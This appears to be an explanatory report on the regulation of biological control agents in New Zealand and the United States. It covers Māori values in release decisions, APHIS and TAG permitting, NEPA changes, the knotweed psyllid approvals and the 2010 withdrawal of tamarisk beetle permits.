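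Most of the bill would take effect up to two years after it became law. New Zealand holds a general election in November 2026. If Parliament dissolves before passing the bill, the bill will lapse unless the new Parliament votes to revive it.

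## Māori values and the Treaty of Waitangi in release decisions

The HSNO Act also requires officials to consider how a new organism would affect Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people, and their relationship with land, water and living things. Officials don't need anyone's consent, but Ngāi Tahu, the main tribe of the South Island, wants releases to require its agreement.

The British Crown and many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. In the English text the chiefs ceded sovereignty, while in the Māori text they granted a right to govern and kept their own authority over lands and treasures. Many modern laws therefore refer to the Treaty's principles, such as partnership and protection, rather than to its wording.

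Several Māori terms recur in release decisions:

- *taonga*: treasured things, including species, waters and places;
- *kaitiakitanga*: guardianship of them for future generations;
- *whakapapa*: genealogy, which connects people with plants, animals and places;
- *mauri*: the life force that sustains a living thing or an ecosystem;
- *tikanga*: customary values and practices;
- *iwi* and *hapū*: tribes and sub-tribes;
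- *mana whenua*: the people with customary authority over an area.

### How strong the legal duty is

Section 6(d) requires everyone who exercises powers under the Act to take into account the relationship of Māori, their culture and their traditions with ancestral lands, waters, sacred sites, "valued flora and fauna, and other taonga". "Valued" flora can include an introduced plant that Māori use. The next item in section 6 is the economic benefits and costs of the organism, and the Act does not rank either item above the other. Section 8 requires the same people to take into account the principles of the Treaty.

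A decision maker who must take something into account has to consider it genuinely but may decide that other things matter more. Section 5 of the Act uses a stronger phrase, "recognise and provide for", but applies it to the capacity of communities to provide for their economic as well as their cultural well-being, so tomato growers could rely on it too. The Conservation Act 1987 goes further and must be administered to "give effect to" the Treaty's principles. The strongest duty would be to obtain consent, which Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu seeks in its *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Policy 2025* (2025).

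| Duty | Where it appears | Could officials approve something that Māori oppose? |
|---|---|---|
| Take into account | HSNO Act, sections 6(d) and 8 | Yes, after considering the objection |
| Recognise and provide for | HSNO Act, section 5 | Yes, but they should make some provision for the interest |
| Give effect to | Conservation Act 1987 | Only if approval is consistent with the Treaty's principles |
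| Obtain agreement | Ngāi Tahu's policy | No |

Cultural harm also counts when the EPA weighs benefits against adverse effects, because the Act's definition of the environment includes cultural conditions. But section 36 sets minimum standards that benefits can't override, and none of them mentions culture. If an agent would damage a cultural relationship but cause none of the harms in section 36, the EPA can refuse it only by deciding that the damage, together with any other harm, matters at least as much as the benefits.

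### Advice and engagement before an application

Ngā Kaihautū Tikanga Taiao is the EPA's statutory Māori advisory committee. The EPA's predecessor set it up in 1998, and Parliament gave it statutory backing in 2003, according to Kirkpatrick's (2025) review, *Auckland Council pest plant biological control*. The EPA's board appoints its four to eight members. They advise on applications and can bring in experts on tikanga or the Treaty, but they don't claim to represent a single Māori view. They describe themselves as "process guardians", whose job is to make sure the EPA hears different views.

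According to Landcare Research's *Applications to release biocontrol agents*, applicants must engage with relevant Māori groups before lodging an application and summarize the outcome in it. Applicants usually contact Te Herenga, the EPA's network of Māori environmental practitioners, and groups near the first release site. If an application could have a large impact on Māori, the EPA can help assemble a reference group of three to five specialists, usually at the applicant's expense.

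Some tribes have their own expert committees. Ngāi Tahu's tribal council, Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu, established an HSNO committee in 2003 and appoints members for their knowledge of the subject. The committee responds to applications on behalf of the tribe, but the 18 local councils that make up the tribal council may take a different position. The Ngāpuhi tribe also has an HSNO committee.

Kirkpatrick examined 37 applications from 1999 to 2022 and found that an average of 8 percent of the people whom applicants contacted before lodgement replied, or between five and six replies per application. Māori groups sent an average of 9 percent of the later public submissions. One tribe, Ngāi Tahu, or its sub-tribes wrote 26 of the 51 Māori submissions on record with the EPA.

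Applicants have sometimes treated silence as implied approval, which is a poor inference. Landcare Research (2015) compiled replies about agents for moth plant, a climbing weed. One group was happy for the release to go ahead, while another wrote that it lacked the capacity to engage further. Many agencies besides the EPA ask the same people for comments. Paying them for their time, as Ngāi Tahu requests in its policy and some applicants have done, would probably improve the evidence more than sending the same email to more people.

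### Tutsan: support with reservations

Ngāi Tahu made a submission when a farmers' group applied to release a moth and a leaf beetle to control tutsan. Scoop's *Moth and beetle join forces in the fight against tutsan* reports that all 13 submissions supported the moth and that two opposed the beetle.

Ngāi Tahu supported the moth, but with reservations. Kirkpatrick cites its submission among several which accepted that benefits could outweigh the general undesirability of another foreign species. She also cites its complaint about the phrase "highly unlikely". Scientists use the phrase because tests can't rule out all harm, but readers who haven't seen the EPA's definitions may take it for guesswork.

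The EPA approved both insects. Landcare Research's host-range results were reassuring on both Māori concern for native species and the minimum standards in section 36, so the EPA could have reached its decision on the moth without sections 6(d) and 8. A case in which Māori concerns and the minimum standards conflict would be a better test of those two sections.

### The psyllid wasp: objections and approval

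The application to release *Tamarixia triozae*, a parasitic wasp that attacks the tomato potato psyllid, came closer to such a conflict. In a call for submissions that Scoop published in February 2016, the EPA warned that nothing would restrict the wasp's movement or its interaction with other species after release.

The Māori submissions that Kirkpatrick cites took different positions. Ngāpuhi's committee doubted that the host-range tests were sufficient, urged precaution and thought that engagement had come too late. Tahuri Whenua, a collective of Māori growers, objected that applicants treated Māori as spectators. It also wanted the assessment to cover all the wasp's direct and indirect relationships with other species, not just its most likely hosts. Ngāi Tahu accepted that benefits could outweigh the drawbacks of a new organism.

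The EPA approved the wasp, as the NZ Herald reported. To do so, its committee had to accept that the wasp was unlikely to displace native species significantly and that the benefits outweighed the harm. Better host-range data might have resolved Ngāpuhi's doubts about the tests, but not the complaint that Māori had joined the process too late.

The committee also had little room for compromise because a full approval can't require monitoring. Monitoring is one of the requests Māori make most consistently, partly because guardians need to know what is happening in their area.

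Ngāi Tahu also criticized the host-range tests for the greenhouse whitefly agent that the EPA refused in 2014. Weak evidence about native species is a reason for refusal under the Act's ordinary tests, so this refusal doesn't show that cultural objections carry more weight than the wasp case suggests.

### Which species to test

Some Māori submitters want mana whenua to choose some of the species for host-range tests. A plant can be a taonga without being closely related to the target weed, so the usual test list may omit it.

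Whakapapa differs from a scientific family tree because its purpose is to keep the relationships of a particular place in balance, according to the scholar Mere Roberts, whose work Kirkpatrick summarizes. One whakapapa of the kūmara, or sweet potato, includes the caterpillars that attack the plant and the rats that eat the harvested tubers. People could in principle add a new insect, but Roberts argues that foreign species have arrived too quickly and in too great a number for the existing system to absorb them.

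Testing more taonga would partly restore the old "safeguard" list of unrelated plants, and it would rarely find an unexpected host. The applicants seeking to release a wasp against Sydney golden wattle, an Australian tree, saw no need for further tests on New Zealand plants. Landcare Research's *Application to release Sydney golden wattle gall wasp* cites observations since 1982 in South Africa, where the wasp had attacked only the weed and, occasionally, its nearest relative. This was a reasonable scientific argument because New Zealand has no native wattles. Scoop reports that the EPA approved the wasp after receiving 31 submissions in favor, 16 against and 2 neutral.

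Results from abroad can still leave people unconvinced. In Landcare Research's *Responses from iwi, hapū and other māori organisations*, a correspondent asked how tests of barberry insects in Chile could give confidence about New Zealand's native plants. Testing a few culturally important species would answer that question directly, even if the result is predictable, and seems a small addition to a program that already takes years.

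Other concerns involve indirect effects that host-range tests can't detect. Manaaki Whenua Landcare Research's *Māori Reference Group Report* (2015) notes that in some regions the weed tradescantia has replaced the native vegetation where īnanga, a small native fish, spawn. An agent that controlled the weed could therefore harm the fish without attacking any native plant. Ngāi Tahu had also reported that kererū, the native pigeon, feed on broom. The group still preferred native habitats and fully supported the aims of biological control, but it asked applicants to identify any useful role a weed had acquired and any plans to replace it with native plants.

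### Weighing culture against economic benefit

An insect's effect on mauri is much harder to assess than its effect on a spawning ground, because no experiment can measure it. Nor can it be expressed in the same unit as the value of a tomato crop. The two can still be compared, as Māori groups already do when they judge proposed releases. Some groups oppose every new foreign organism, while others accept one if it would reduce pesticide use or control a destructive pest.

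Cultural values can also support either approving or rejecting a release. Removing a weed that smothers native forest may restore mauri, and rejecting the agent may leave the forest to decline or require more herbicide. If no benefit could outweigh a cultural objection, one group's objection could stop a release that another group wanted for its own forest.

The reference group's criticism is more about who weighs local knowledge. Its members explained that iwi share this knowledge assuming that decision makers will weigh it according to iwi tikanga and priorities. A national committee then compares it with everyone else's interests. People in Waikato, for example, might give more weight to īnanga spawning grounds than a committee concerned with tradescantia across the whole country would.

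The EPA has responded by changing how it handles evidence. According to Kirkpatrick, the framework the EPA published in 2020 for mātauranga, or Māori knowledge, compares mātauranga and Western science to the two hulls of a canoe traveling in the same direction. The framework is meant to prevent decision makers from dismissing evidence because of the tradition it comes from. It should help them assess a claim about where fish spawn, which local people may have observed for generations, but it can't determine how much harm to mauri a larger harvest would justify.

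The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2025) took a similar approach under a different law, the Resource Management Act, in a case where the Ngāti Awa tribe had raised its role as guardian. The majority saw nothing to gain from going directly to that law's general principles, because the lower court had already considered such matters as they arose on the evidence. If the EPA does the same, tribes that can't afford to prepare evidence will be at a disadvantage.

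### Consultation or consent

Ngāi Tahu supports biological control in principle, but its policy is that the Crown should require the tribe's agreement before any new organism is released. The case for requiring agreement is strongest for classical agents, which are meant to establish permanently. The Treaty's Māori text promised chiefs continued authority over their treasures, and consultation does little to protect that authority if officials can introduce such a species over a tribe's objection.

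The argument for requiring consultation but not consent is that the Treaty also gave the Crown a right to govern, and an agent's effects extend well beyond any one tribe. Giving every group a veto could also block many releases, as could giving one to neighboring countries. Auckland alone has 19 recognized mana whenua groups.

Kirkpatrick reports that Auckland Council nevertheless now lets any mana whenua group veto the council's own releases in that group's area. Some releases have gone ahead and others have stopped. The council had interviewed representatives of 18 of the 19 groups, and none ruled out their people supporting biological control in future.

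A veto over release sites, however, can't keep out an insect that flies in from the next district. Consent to the agent itself has to come before the national approval, and ideally before researchers spend years on tests. Kirkpatrick recommends that mana whenua help choose which weeds to target. Unlike Australia, New Zealand makes no separate decision on targets, so such an agreement would have no legal force, but reaching one could reveal a conflict over īnanga or kererū while the plan was still easy to change.

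### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Ngāi Tahu approved its current policy in May 2025, mainly in response to the proposed Gene Technology Bill, which would take genetically modified organisms out of the HSNO Act. According to the policy, the bill would establish a Māori advisory committee and require the regulator to have regard to its advice. The regulator would also assess any material harm to a guardian's relationship with a species or place, but only if the harm resulted from an environmental risk. A tribe that objected to the genetic modification itself as a breach of whakapapa would find it harder to have that objection considered.

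The EPA still cites engagement in support of its approvals of ordinary biological control agents. When it approved a weevil and a rust fungus against Darwin's barberry in 2025, its general manager said the decision followed engagement with mana whenua, according to Scoop's *EPA Approves Two Biological Controls To Combat Noxious Weed*.

Ngāi Tahu also expects public notice of every application to release a new organism. The 2026 amendment bill would instead limit automatic notice and end submitters' right to require a hearing. Tribes would then depend more on the EPA to recognize that a release affects them, and officials could be less likely to do so if they mistake a low response rate for lack of interest.

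## United States review: the weed advisory group, APHIS permits and environmental assessment

The United States has no single act covering biological control, unlike New Zealand, which regulates all new organisms under one act. A release must instead satisfy several laws that Congress wrote mainly for other purposes. The Plant Protection Act of 2000 gives authority over biological control agents to APHIS, the agriculture department's animal and plant health service. Issuing a permit counts as a federal action, so two environmental laws also apply. The Endangered Species Act protects listed species, and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the effects of their actions and publish their findings.

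The Plant Protection Act leans toward approval. It states that biological control is "often a desirable, low-risk means" of dealing with pests and that the department should facilitate it where feasible, as cited in APHIS's *Technical Advisory Group for Biological Control Agents of Weeds Manual* (2025). APHIS issues the permits, but it also funds research on agents and helps to rear, release and monitor them. New Zealand separates these roles more clearly, since Landcare Research usually applies for weed agents and the country's Environmental Protection Authority decides.

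### A committee that only advises

Researchers who want to release a new weed agent usually consult the Technical Advisory Group, or TAG. It began in 1957 as a subcommittee of five agencies from the interior and agriculture departments. Its members advised on whether everyone regarded a plant as a weed, how to handle conflicts of interest, and which other plants to test. They began exchanging proposals informally with Canada in 1962. From 1971 they also contacted Mexican officials, because the border would not stop an introduced insect. The FAO code recommended consulting neighboring countries later, in 1995.

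The group took its present form in 1987. Thirteen federal agencies may each appoint a member, including the Forest Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service, the Bureau of Indian Affairs and the Army Corps of Engineers. APHIS may add a government employee from the National Plant Board, which represents state plant regulators, and another from the Weed Science Society of America. APHIS says that because of this membership, TAG's meetings are exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally opens such meetings to the public. Beekeepers, nurseries and conservation groups have no seat, although members can ask outsiders for information.

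The chair reads every member's review, checks the criticisms against the data and writes one recommendation. Members don't vote on it. In the manual's example, eight reviews in favor and four against would not guarantee a favorable recommendation, and one reviewer's unresolved objection would not prevent one. No member therefore has a veto like the one each agriculture minister holds under Australia's 1984 Act, but the chair has a great deal of influence, especially when few members reply. Under APHIS's *Technical Advisory Group Charter*, an agency that misses the deadline without asking for more time counts as not opposing the petition, although its silence is weak evidence of approval, as it is in New Zealand's consultations with Māori groups.

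APHIS can reject TAG's advice, though according to the manual the two have usually agreed. Researchers may also petition APHIS directly, without a TAG recommendation, according to Scoles, Cuda and colleagues in *How Scientists Obtain Approval to Release Organisms for Classical Biological Control*.

### From the test list to the permit

Researchers can show TAG a proposed list of test plants before they have chosen an agent. Adding a plant at this stage is much easier than learning, after years of work, that a reviewer wanted it tested. Researchers also need an APHIS permit to import the insects into a secure containment facility. Scoles and colleagues say the permit takes four to six weeks to obtain.

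Once the tests are complete, the researchers write a petition for release. Canada, Mexico and the United States coordinate their plant-health rules through the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), which has a standard for what the petition should contain. APHIS's manual includes this standard as an appendix. A shared format makes it easier for the three countries to comment on each other's proposals, but each makes its own decision.

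APHIS then reads the petition and TAG's recommendation and decides whether to support the release. If it does, it starts the environmental reviews. If not, it explains why, and the researchers can gather more evidence and submit an amended petition.

The Endangered Species Act review depends on the expected effect on listed species and their critical habitat:

- If APHIS expects no effect, it doesn't have to consult the wildlife agencies.
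- If the agent may affect a listed species but is unlikely to harm it, APHIS writes a biological assessment and asks the Fish and Wildlife Service to agree in writing.
- If harm is likely, APHIS must enter formal consultation, which it does only in very rare cases.

APHIS also writes to Native American tribes in any area the agent is likely to inhabit or affect, usually before publishing its environmental assessment. If a tribe requests consultation, APHIS pauses the review until it ends. A tribe can therefore delay a release, but it doesn't have the power of consent that Ngāi Tahu seeks in New Zealand.

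The environmental assessment is a short public document on the likely good and bad effects of releasing the agent. APHIS's 2025 manual describes a 30-day comment period, after which the agency either makes a "finding of no significant impact" or concludes that it needs a much longer environmental impact statement. If it makes that finding, APHIS can issue permits to remove the agent from containment and release it.

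The receiving state must also approve the permit. State officials sometimes write their own review, such as the California Department of Food & Agriculture's *Aphalara itadori* (2024), which covers an insect that attacks knotweed.

### Agents that attack insects

TAG reviews only weed agents. A wasp that attacks a crop pest goes to APHIS by another route, and its petition follows a separate NAPPO standard. The later steps are similar. For example, APHIS wrote an environmental assessment and answered public comments for *Diaphorencyrtus aligarhensis*, a wasp whose larvae develop in the Asian citrus psyllid, which spreads a serious citrus disease.

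According to its manual, APHIS's authority over a biological control agent depends on the risk that the agent poses as a plant pest. Weed agents clearly pose such a risk, but wasps that kill insects fit this criterion less well, as they also do under ISPM 3. If the species most likely to be harmed is a native butterfly that pollinates little, its protection depends mainly on the two environmental laws.

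### Disclosure and harm

NEPA doesn't forbid harm, so an agency could accurately forecast that a release would badly damage a common wildflower, publish that forecast, explain why it wanted to go ahead, and still comply with the law. The Endangered Species Act is stronger because it requires agencies to ensure their actions are unlikely to jeopardize the survival of a listed species. Native plants that aren't on the federal list have no comparable protection.

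In practice, APHIS has been stricter than NEPA requires. *Petition and Permitting*, an older APHIS guide, explains that the agency typically doesn't support a release if significant impacts are possible, and so wouldn't prepare an impact statement for one. Under this practice, NEPA's disclosure rule works much like New Zealand's minimum standards, except that no statute lists the forbidden harms and APHIS can change the practice at will. The corresponding passage in the 2025 manual omits this explanation.

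Applicants carry the initial burden of proof because they must produce the host-range tests. They can also help write the government's analysis. Scoles and colleagues describe scientists submitting a draft environmental assessment with their application. This saves time and puts the people who know the insect best in charge of the details, but the first account the public reads may then come largely from people who want the release.

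Anyone may comment on an assessment, without owning land or showing a loss. Commenters can't require a public hearing, though submitters in New Zealand currently can. They can also sue, but only if they show that the release would injure them in some way. They must then show that APHIS skipped a required step or ignored important evidence. If they win, the court will normally send the decision back to APHIS for more work. A win may have little practical effect if the insects have already spread, as happened with the tamarisk leaf beetle, for which APHIS withdrew its permits in 2010.

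### The knotweed psyllid: 70 plants and 300 comments

Japanese, giant and hybrid (Bohemian) knotweed are tall Asian plants that crowd out native vegetation along rivers and can crack asphalt. A stem fragment 4 centimeters long can grow into a new plant. Researchers proposed to control the knotweeds with *Aphalara itadori*, a sap-sucking Japanese insect (a psyllid) that had already been released in England. They had two populations of the insect, one from Kyushu in southern Japan and one from Hokkaido in the north, which do best on different knotweeds.

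APHIS's *Field Release of the Knotweed Psyllid Aphalara itadori* (2020) describes tests on 70 plant species or varieties. Nine were the target weeds and their ornamental varieties, 54 were other members of their family, and 7 came from other families. The family has 442 species in North America north of Mexico, so the researchers tested roughly one in eight. For every member of the family officially listed as threatened or endangered, they tested either the plant itself or a close relative.

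The psyllids developed poorly on everything except knotweed. The three plants that most needed a closer look were buckwheat (a minor crop), fringed bindweed (a native plant) and creeping wirevine (an imported garden plant). In ten attempts to sustain psyllids on buckwheat alone, nine populations soon died out. The tenth started with 30 adults and had only four in the third generation.

The evidence has two weak points. For the Kyushu population, the researchers tested 30 of the plant species only in cages that also held knotweed or, in some cases, other test plants, and each plant had less than half the exposure to egg-laying females that it would have had in a no-choice test. APHIS also told commenters that the psyllid couldn't reproduce and persist on other plants, which was more than the tests had shown. In one trial on creeping wirevine, the number of adults increased from 3 to 13 to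 56 over three generations, until the plants died back. Wirevine isn't native and has little economic value, so the result gave little reason to refuse the release.

TAG recommended the release on 28 October 2013. The biological assessment is dated October 2016, and the Fish and Wildlife Service agreed with it in April 2018. APHIS opened the environmental assessment to comment on 28 May 2019. In a bulletin that month, APHIS (2019) said it would make its finding and begin issuing permits if the public raised no significant concerns.

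APHIS received 220 public comments in 30 days, then allowed another 60 days and received 80 more. Of the 300 comments, 169 supported the release and 131 opposed it or raised concerns, mostly about bees. Knotweed flowers late in the year, when bees have little else to feed on, and beekeepers sell its honey. Their complaint resembled that of the Australian beekeepers who valued Paterson's curse.

APHIS was most convincing when it compared the psyllid with existing efforts to control knotweed. Twenty-six states listed knotweed as a noxious weed or something similar, and herbicide can remove all the flowers from a site within a season, whereas an insect would reduce the plant over years and leave some of it standing. The agency was less convincing about what would replace the knotweed. It predicted that native plants "should immediately re-establish", then conceded that other invasive weeds might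 move in and that some sites might need replanting. Commenters asked APHIS to provide plants for this, and it replied that doing so was outside its mandate. It also accepted that beekeepers might eventually produce less knotweed honey, but didn't estimate how much less.

APHIS warned in its assessment that damage to other plants might "not be easily reversed" and that releasing the psyllid at one site amounts to releasing it everywhere that suits it. These warnings did not lead it to set a higher standard of evidence. APHIS also decided that the permits needed no special conditions. The researchers planned to start with a few isolated sites, release 20,000 insects at each and look for feeding on other plants, but this plan seems to have been voluntary.

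On 30 November 2020, the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of an Environmental Assessment* (2020) announced the finding of no significant impact and the decision to issue a permit, seven years after TAG's recommendation. Public comment took up 90 days of that period.

### A second review for the Murakami strain

The approval covered only the Kyushu and Hokkaido populations. Laboratories had bred both for more than a decade, and the Kyushu psyllids were struggling to establish in Canada and England. In June 2021 an applicant asked to release psyllids from Murakami, on Japan's main island. Murakami's climate and day length are closer to those of the main infested regions of the United States, and this population does particularly well on hybrid knotweed, the most common kind in the United States.

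APHIS wrote a supplemental assessment instead of relying on the first one. That was a reasonable precaution, since the two earlier populations had differed in how well they grew on each knotweed and differed slightly in which other plants they used. New Zealand's experience with the moth *Cydia succedana*, whose releases included an untested population, is another good reason to check a new source.

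| | Kyushu and Hokkaido | Murakami |
|---|---|---|
| Petition or request | 2012 | June 2021 |
| Assessment opened to comment | May 2019 | February 2023 |
| Comments received | 300 | 9 |
| Critical comments | 131 | 0 |
| Approval announced | November 2020 | June 2026 |

All nine comments supported the release. One suggested starting gradually and monitoring for unexpected effects, which APHIS said it already planned to do. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of a Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment* (2026) announced the approval on 22 June 2026, more than three years after comments closed.

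No one objected, so objections didn't cause that delay. APHIS doesn't seem to have spent the time learning either, since nine supportive comments gave it little new to investigate. A faster decision would have required more staff or simpler paperwork, and cutting public comment would have saved about a month.

### Strawberry guava and local consent

The two psyllid approvals applied to the contiguous United States. APHIS wrote a separate assessment for Alaska, asked for comments on it and later made a finding of no significant impact there too. Reviewing distant states separately makes biological sense and lets residents influence the decision for their own state.

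Hawaii had the best-known dispute of this kind, over strawberry guava. The tree, which comes from Brazil, forms dense thickets in native forest, and APHIS's manual lists it as an example of a plant that is highly invasive in natural ecosystems. But many residents pick and eat the fruit, and some of them objected strongly when scientists proposed releasing a Brazilian scale insect that weakens the tree and reduces its fruiting. Officials eventually released the insect.

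As with Paterson's curse, the objectors feared that the insect would succeed, and the federal process handles such objections awkwardly. TAG can point out a conflict of interest, and an assessment can list a plant's uses, but nobody formally decides whether the public wants the plant suppressed, which is the first question in Australia's system.

The state's approval therefore matters more in Hawaii than on the mainland. If Oregon refused the knotweed psyllid, the insect could still spread there from Washington, but an ocean separates Hawaii from every other state, so its refusal has a real chance of keeping an insect out. However, people in Hawaii who want to keep their guava can't opt out of a release that the state approves.

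### What changed in 2025 and 2026

For decades, agencies followed national NEPA regulations issued by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. The council withdrew them in an interim rule of 25 February 2025. USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), an interim rule of 3 July, then replaced the separate NEPA regulations of the department's agencies, including APHIS, with a single departmental set. USDA made the change final, with minor revisions, from 3 April 2026. In its announcement, reprinted by Lassen News as *USDA finalizes historic regulatory reform in National Environmental Policy Act final rule*, the department said it had reduced the volume of regulations by 66 percent.

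Congress has not repealed NEPA, so a permit to release a new agent still needs review under it. It is much less certain that APHIS must let the public comment. The statute sets no comment period for environmental assessments, and in its replies on the psyllid APHIS said it "normally" allowed 30 days. PolicyRisk's *USDA Rewrites Environmental Review Rules in the Great NEPA Reset* reports that the department no longer has to publish even a draft impact statement and may ask for comments at any reasonable time. If the longest and most serious reviews no longer require a published draft, a firm duty to take comments on short ones seems unlikely, and APHIS now appears largely free to decide whether to take comments on agents.

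Recent approvals are little help in predicting that choice. APHIS prepared the Murakami assessment under the old rules, and its call for comments on Alaska has a 2025 docket number, so it may also have come before the change. Fortozo (2025) reports that the department's agencies may still set their own procedures through guidance, so APHIS could restore a fixed comment period without new regulations.

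Morrison Foerster's *Another Step Change for USDA's GE Regs* explains that since July 2025 APHIS has prepared no NEPA analysis when a developer asks it to stop regulating a genetically engineered organism. APHIS argues that once it finds the organism isn't a plant pest, it has no power to keep regulating it, so an environmental review couldn't inform its decision. This argument doesn't easily extend to weed agents, which APHIS regulates because they eat plants, but it would be easier to apply to a wasp that attacks only insects.

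The Supreme Court has made NEPA lawsuits harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned a proposed railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. Opponents argued that the agency approving it should have studied the additional drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The court disagreed, holding that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. It also described NEPA as purely procedural and told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of its review.

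APHIS must still consider which plants an insect might attack, because the ruling doesn't treat an agent's own spread as a separate project. The deference the ruling requires from courts will probably matter more for indirect effects, such as a bird losing its nesting site when a weed declines. If APHIS covers such an effect in one paragraph when ecologists wanted a field study, a judge now has less reason to intervene.

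## The tamarisk leaf beetle and the permits withdrawn in 2010

APHIS has already dealt with a release that led to a bird losing nesting sites. Tamarisk, or saltcedar, is a Eurasian tree that lines rivers across the western United States. The southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered songbird, often nests in it. In 2001 federal scientists began open releases of leaf beetles (*Diorhabda* species) that strip the tree's leaves. The beetles had reached the flycatcher's nesting areas by 2008. In June 2010 APHIS cancelled the release permits, but this did not remove the beetles already in the field.

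### The weed and the bird

People planted tamarisk as an ornamental, as a windbreak and to stop riverbanks from eroding. In *Tamarix Biocontrol, an Endangered Bird and Regulatory Dysfunction*, Dudley, Bean and colleagues, who worked on the beetles, estimate that the tree occupies more than a million acres of North America. They blame it for displacing native plants, using too much water, making soil saltier and feeding fires. Clearing it without beetles is expensive. High Country News reported in 2010 that one California county's water department spent about $300,000 a year on chainsaws and herbicides.

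The case against tamarisk looks weaker now than it did in 1986, when the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began its research. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher (Empidonax traillii extimus) 5-Year Status Review* (2025) rejects much of the blame placed on the tree and attributes its success largely to dams, groundwater pumping and other changes to rivers. If so, killing tamarisk won't be enough to bring willows back, because the conditions that favored it will remain.

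The flycatcher nests in dense thickets near water. It once nested mainly in willows and similar native plants, but people destroyed much of that habitat. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the bird as endangered in February 1995. The service cites an estimate that 62 percent of the flycatcher's territories include a substantial proportion of tamarisk, but Dudley and colleagues stress that 90 percent of nests are in native or mixed vegetation. Both figures can be right because mixed stands count toward each.

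The beetles harm the bird only by damaging the trees it nests in. They scrape the leaves, which then dry out. Bloodworth (2020), in *Distribution and spread of Tamarisk Beetles Diorhabda spp*, explains that a stripped tree hides a nest less well and leaves it hotter, and that eggs die at about 41°C.

### A distance rule and a day-length limit

USDA had scheduled the first release for June 1995, but the listing meant that it first had to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service. In December 1998 the service agreed that the release was unlikely to harm the flycatcher. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Center for Biological Diversity v. Vilsack*, a 2017 ruling, lists the conditions USDA had proposed:

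- Beetle cages would be at least 200 miles from any tamarisk where flycatchers nested.
- There would be no sites in Arizona or southern Nevada.
- Researchers would watch the caged beetles for a year before releasing any, then monitor for two or three more years before a general release.
- A group of agencies would review the results and could recommend replanting native vegetation.

Officials also relied on day length to confine the beetles. The first species released, from China and Kazakhstan, enters diapause, a winter dormancy, when days shorten. Summer days are shorter in the south, so the beetles went dormant too early to survive there. The expected southern limit was 37 degrees north according to the court record and 38 according to the Fish and Wildlife Service.

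Dudley and colleagues describe the siting rule differently from the court. They say a site had to be either north of 38 degrees or 200 miles from flycatchers nesting in tamarisk. The difference matters for the trial site at Delta, Utah, which meets the latitude rule but is only about 165 miles in a straight line from St George, where flycatchers nest. Delta therefore appears to fail the distance rule, unless officials didn't yet count the St George birds as nesting in tamarisk.

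### From cages to 13 states

Researchers put beetles into field cages in 1999, and USDA issued permits for open releases about a year later. In *How Will Tamarisk Biocontrol Affect Wildlife?*, Dudley, Kuehn and colleagues date the first releases to 2001, at 12 sites.

One trial population, apparently on Nevada's Humboldt River, expanded from 2 hectares to 200 in 2003 and to more than 10,000 in 2004. If those areas were circular, the edge moved about 700 meters in the first year and nearly 5 kilometers in the second. APHIS had assured the Fish and Wildlife Service that the beetles would spread at most "several tens of meters per year", according to *Agriculture Department Forced to Re-examine Tamarisk Leaf-eating Beetle Program* (2009), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group.

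APHIS then proposed a larger program in 13 northern states. The Fish and Wildlife Service warned that the beetles might spread faster than expected and asked for a contingency plan. In its June 2005 environmental assessment, APHIS still assumed that the beetles would spread slowly and would not survive south of 37 degrees. The service accepted those assumptions in July, and releases began in August. APHIS eventually set up 48 sites to breed beetles for further distribution.

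The day-length assumption applied only to the northern species. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, USDA also released three species adapted to southern climates in Texas between 2003 and 2009. They came from Uzbekistan, Crete and Tunisia.

### The release at St George

In 2006, Utah officials collected beetles at the Delta trial site and released them near St George to control tamarisk. (One passage in the court's ruling implies an earlier date.) A 1999 agreement barred the land managers and agencies in the trials from redistributing beetles without a USDA permit. The parties to the later lawsuit disputed whether a USDA employee had told local people how to get around the federal rules or had only explained them.

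The beetles defoliated tamarisk around St George in 2008 and, by that fall, had spread more than 25 miles along the Virgin River into Arizona. At a conference in early 2009, USDA learned that beetles were reproducing as far south as 32 degrees latitude. Dudley and colleagues attribute the change to natural selection. At Pueblo, Colorado, beetles went dormant later in the season in 2008 than in 2003, which helped them survive farther south. Scientists had known this could happen, but High Country News reports that they had expected it to take at least a decade.

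The Center for Biological Diversity and the Maricopa Audubon Society sued on 27 March 2009 to make APHIS reopen its consultation with the Fish and Wildlife Service. APHIS asked to reopen it in May, and the plaintiffs then planned to drop the case. That summer, the beetles stripped the leaves from the tamarisks around St George at the height of the southwestern willow flycatcher's nesting season. The share of flycatcher nests that produced at least one fledgling fell from 70 percent in 2008 to 13 percent in 2009 (Edwards and Woodhouse 2025, *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Monitoring, May-August 2025*).

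### What the memo ended

APHIS announced its decision in a 15 June 2010 memo to state officials (Dowdy, 2010, *USDA APHIS PPQ Moratorium for Biological Control of Saltcedar*).

| Activity | Position after the memo |
|---|---|
| The 13-state program | Ended, except for surveys of past releases |
| New permits for cage or greenhouse studies outside containment | No longer available |
| New permits for interstate movement and release | No longer available |
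| Active permits for interstate movement and release | Cancelled |
| Release from containment or field cages | Not authorized |
| Existing work inside containment | Could continue |
| Beetles already established | Unaffected |

APHIS could resume the program if it and the Fish and Wildlife Service resolved the endangered species issues. APHIS didn't try to eradicate the beetles, because it expected eradication to be expensive, unlikely to work and likely to harm other species.

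APHIS can restrict the movement of plant pests across state lines, but the memo also left a gap within states, and people in some states kept moving the beetles locally. APHIS's *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Conservation Program* (2019) acknowledges this and describes bans on domestic movement as very difficult to enforce. The memo warned of fines of up to $250,000 per violation and possible prosecution under the Endangered Species Act. But APHIS's public notice *Moving Tamarisk Leaf Beetles* gives a maximum fine of $1,100 for an individual's first violation of the Plant Protection Act, if it was not done for money.

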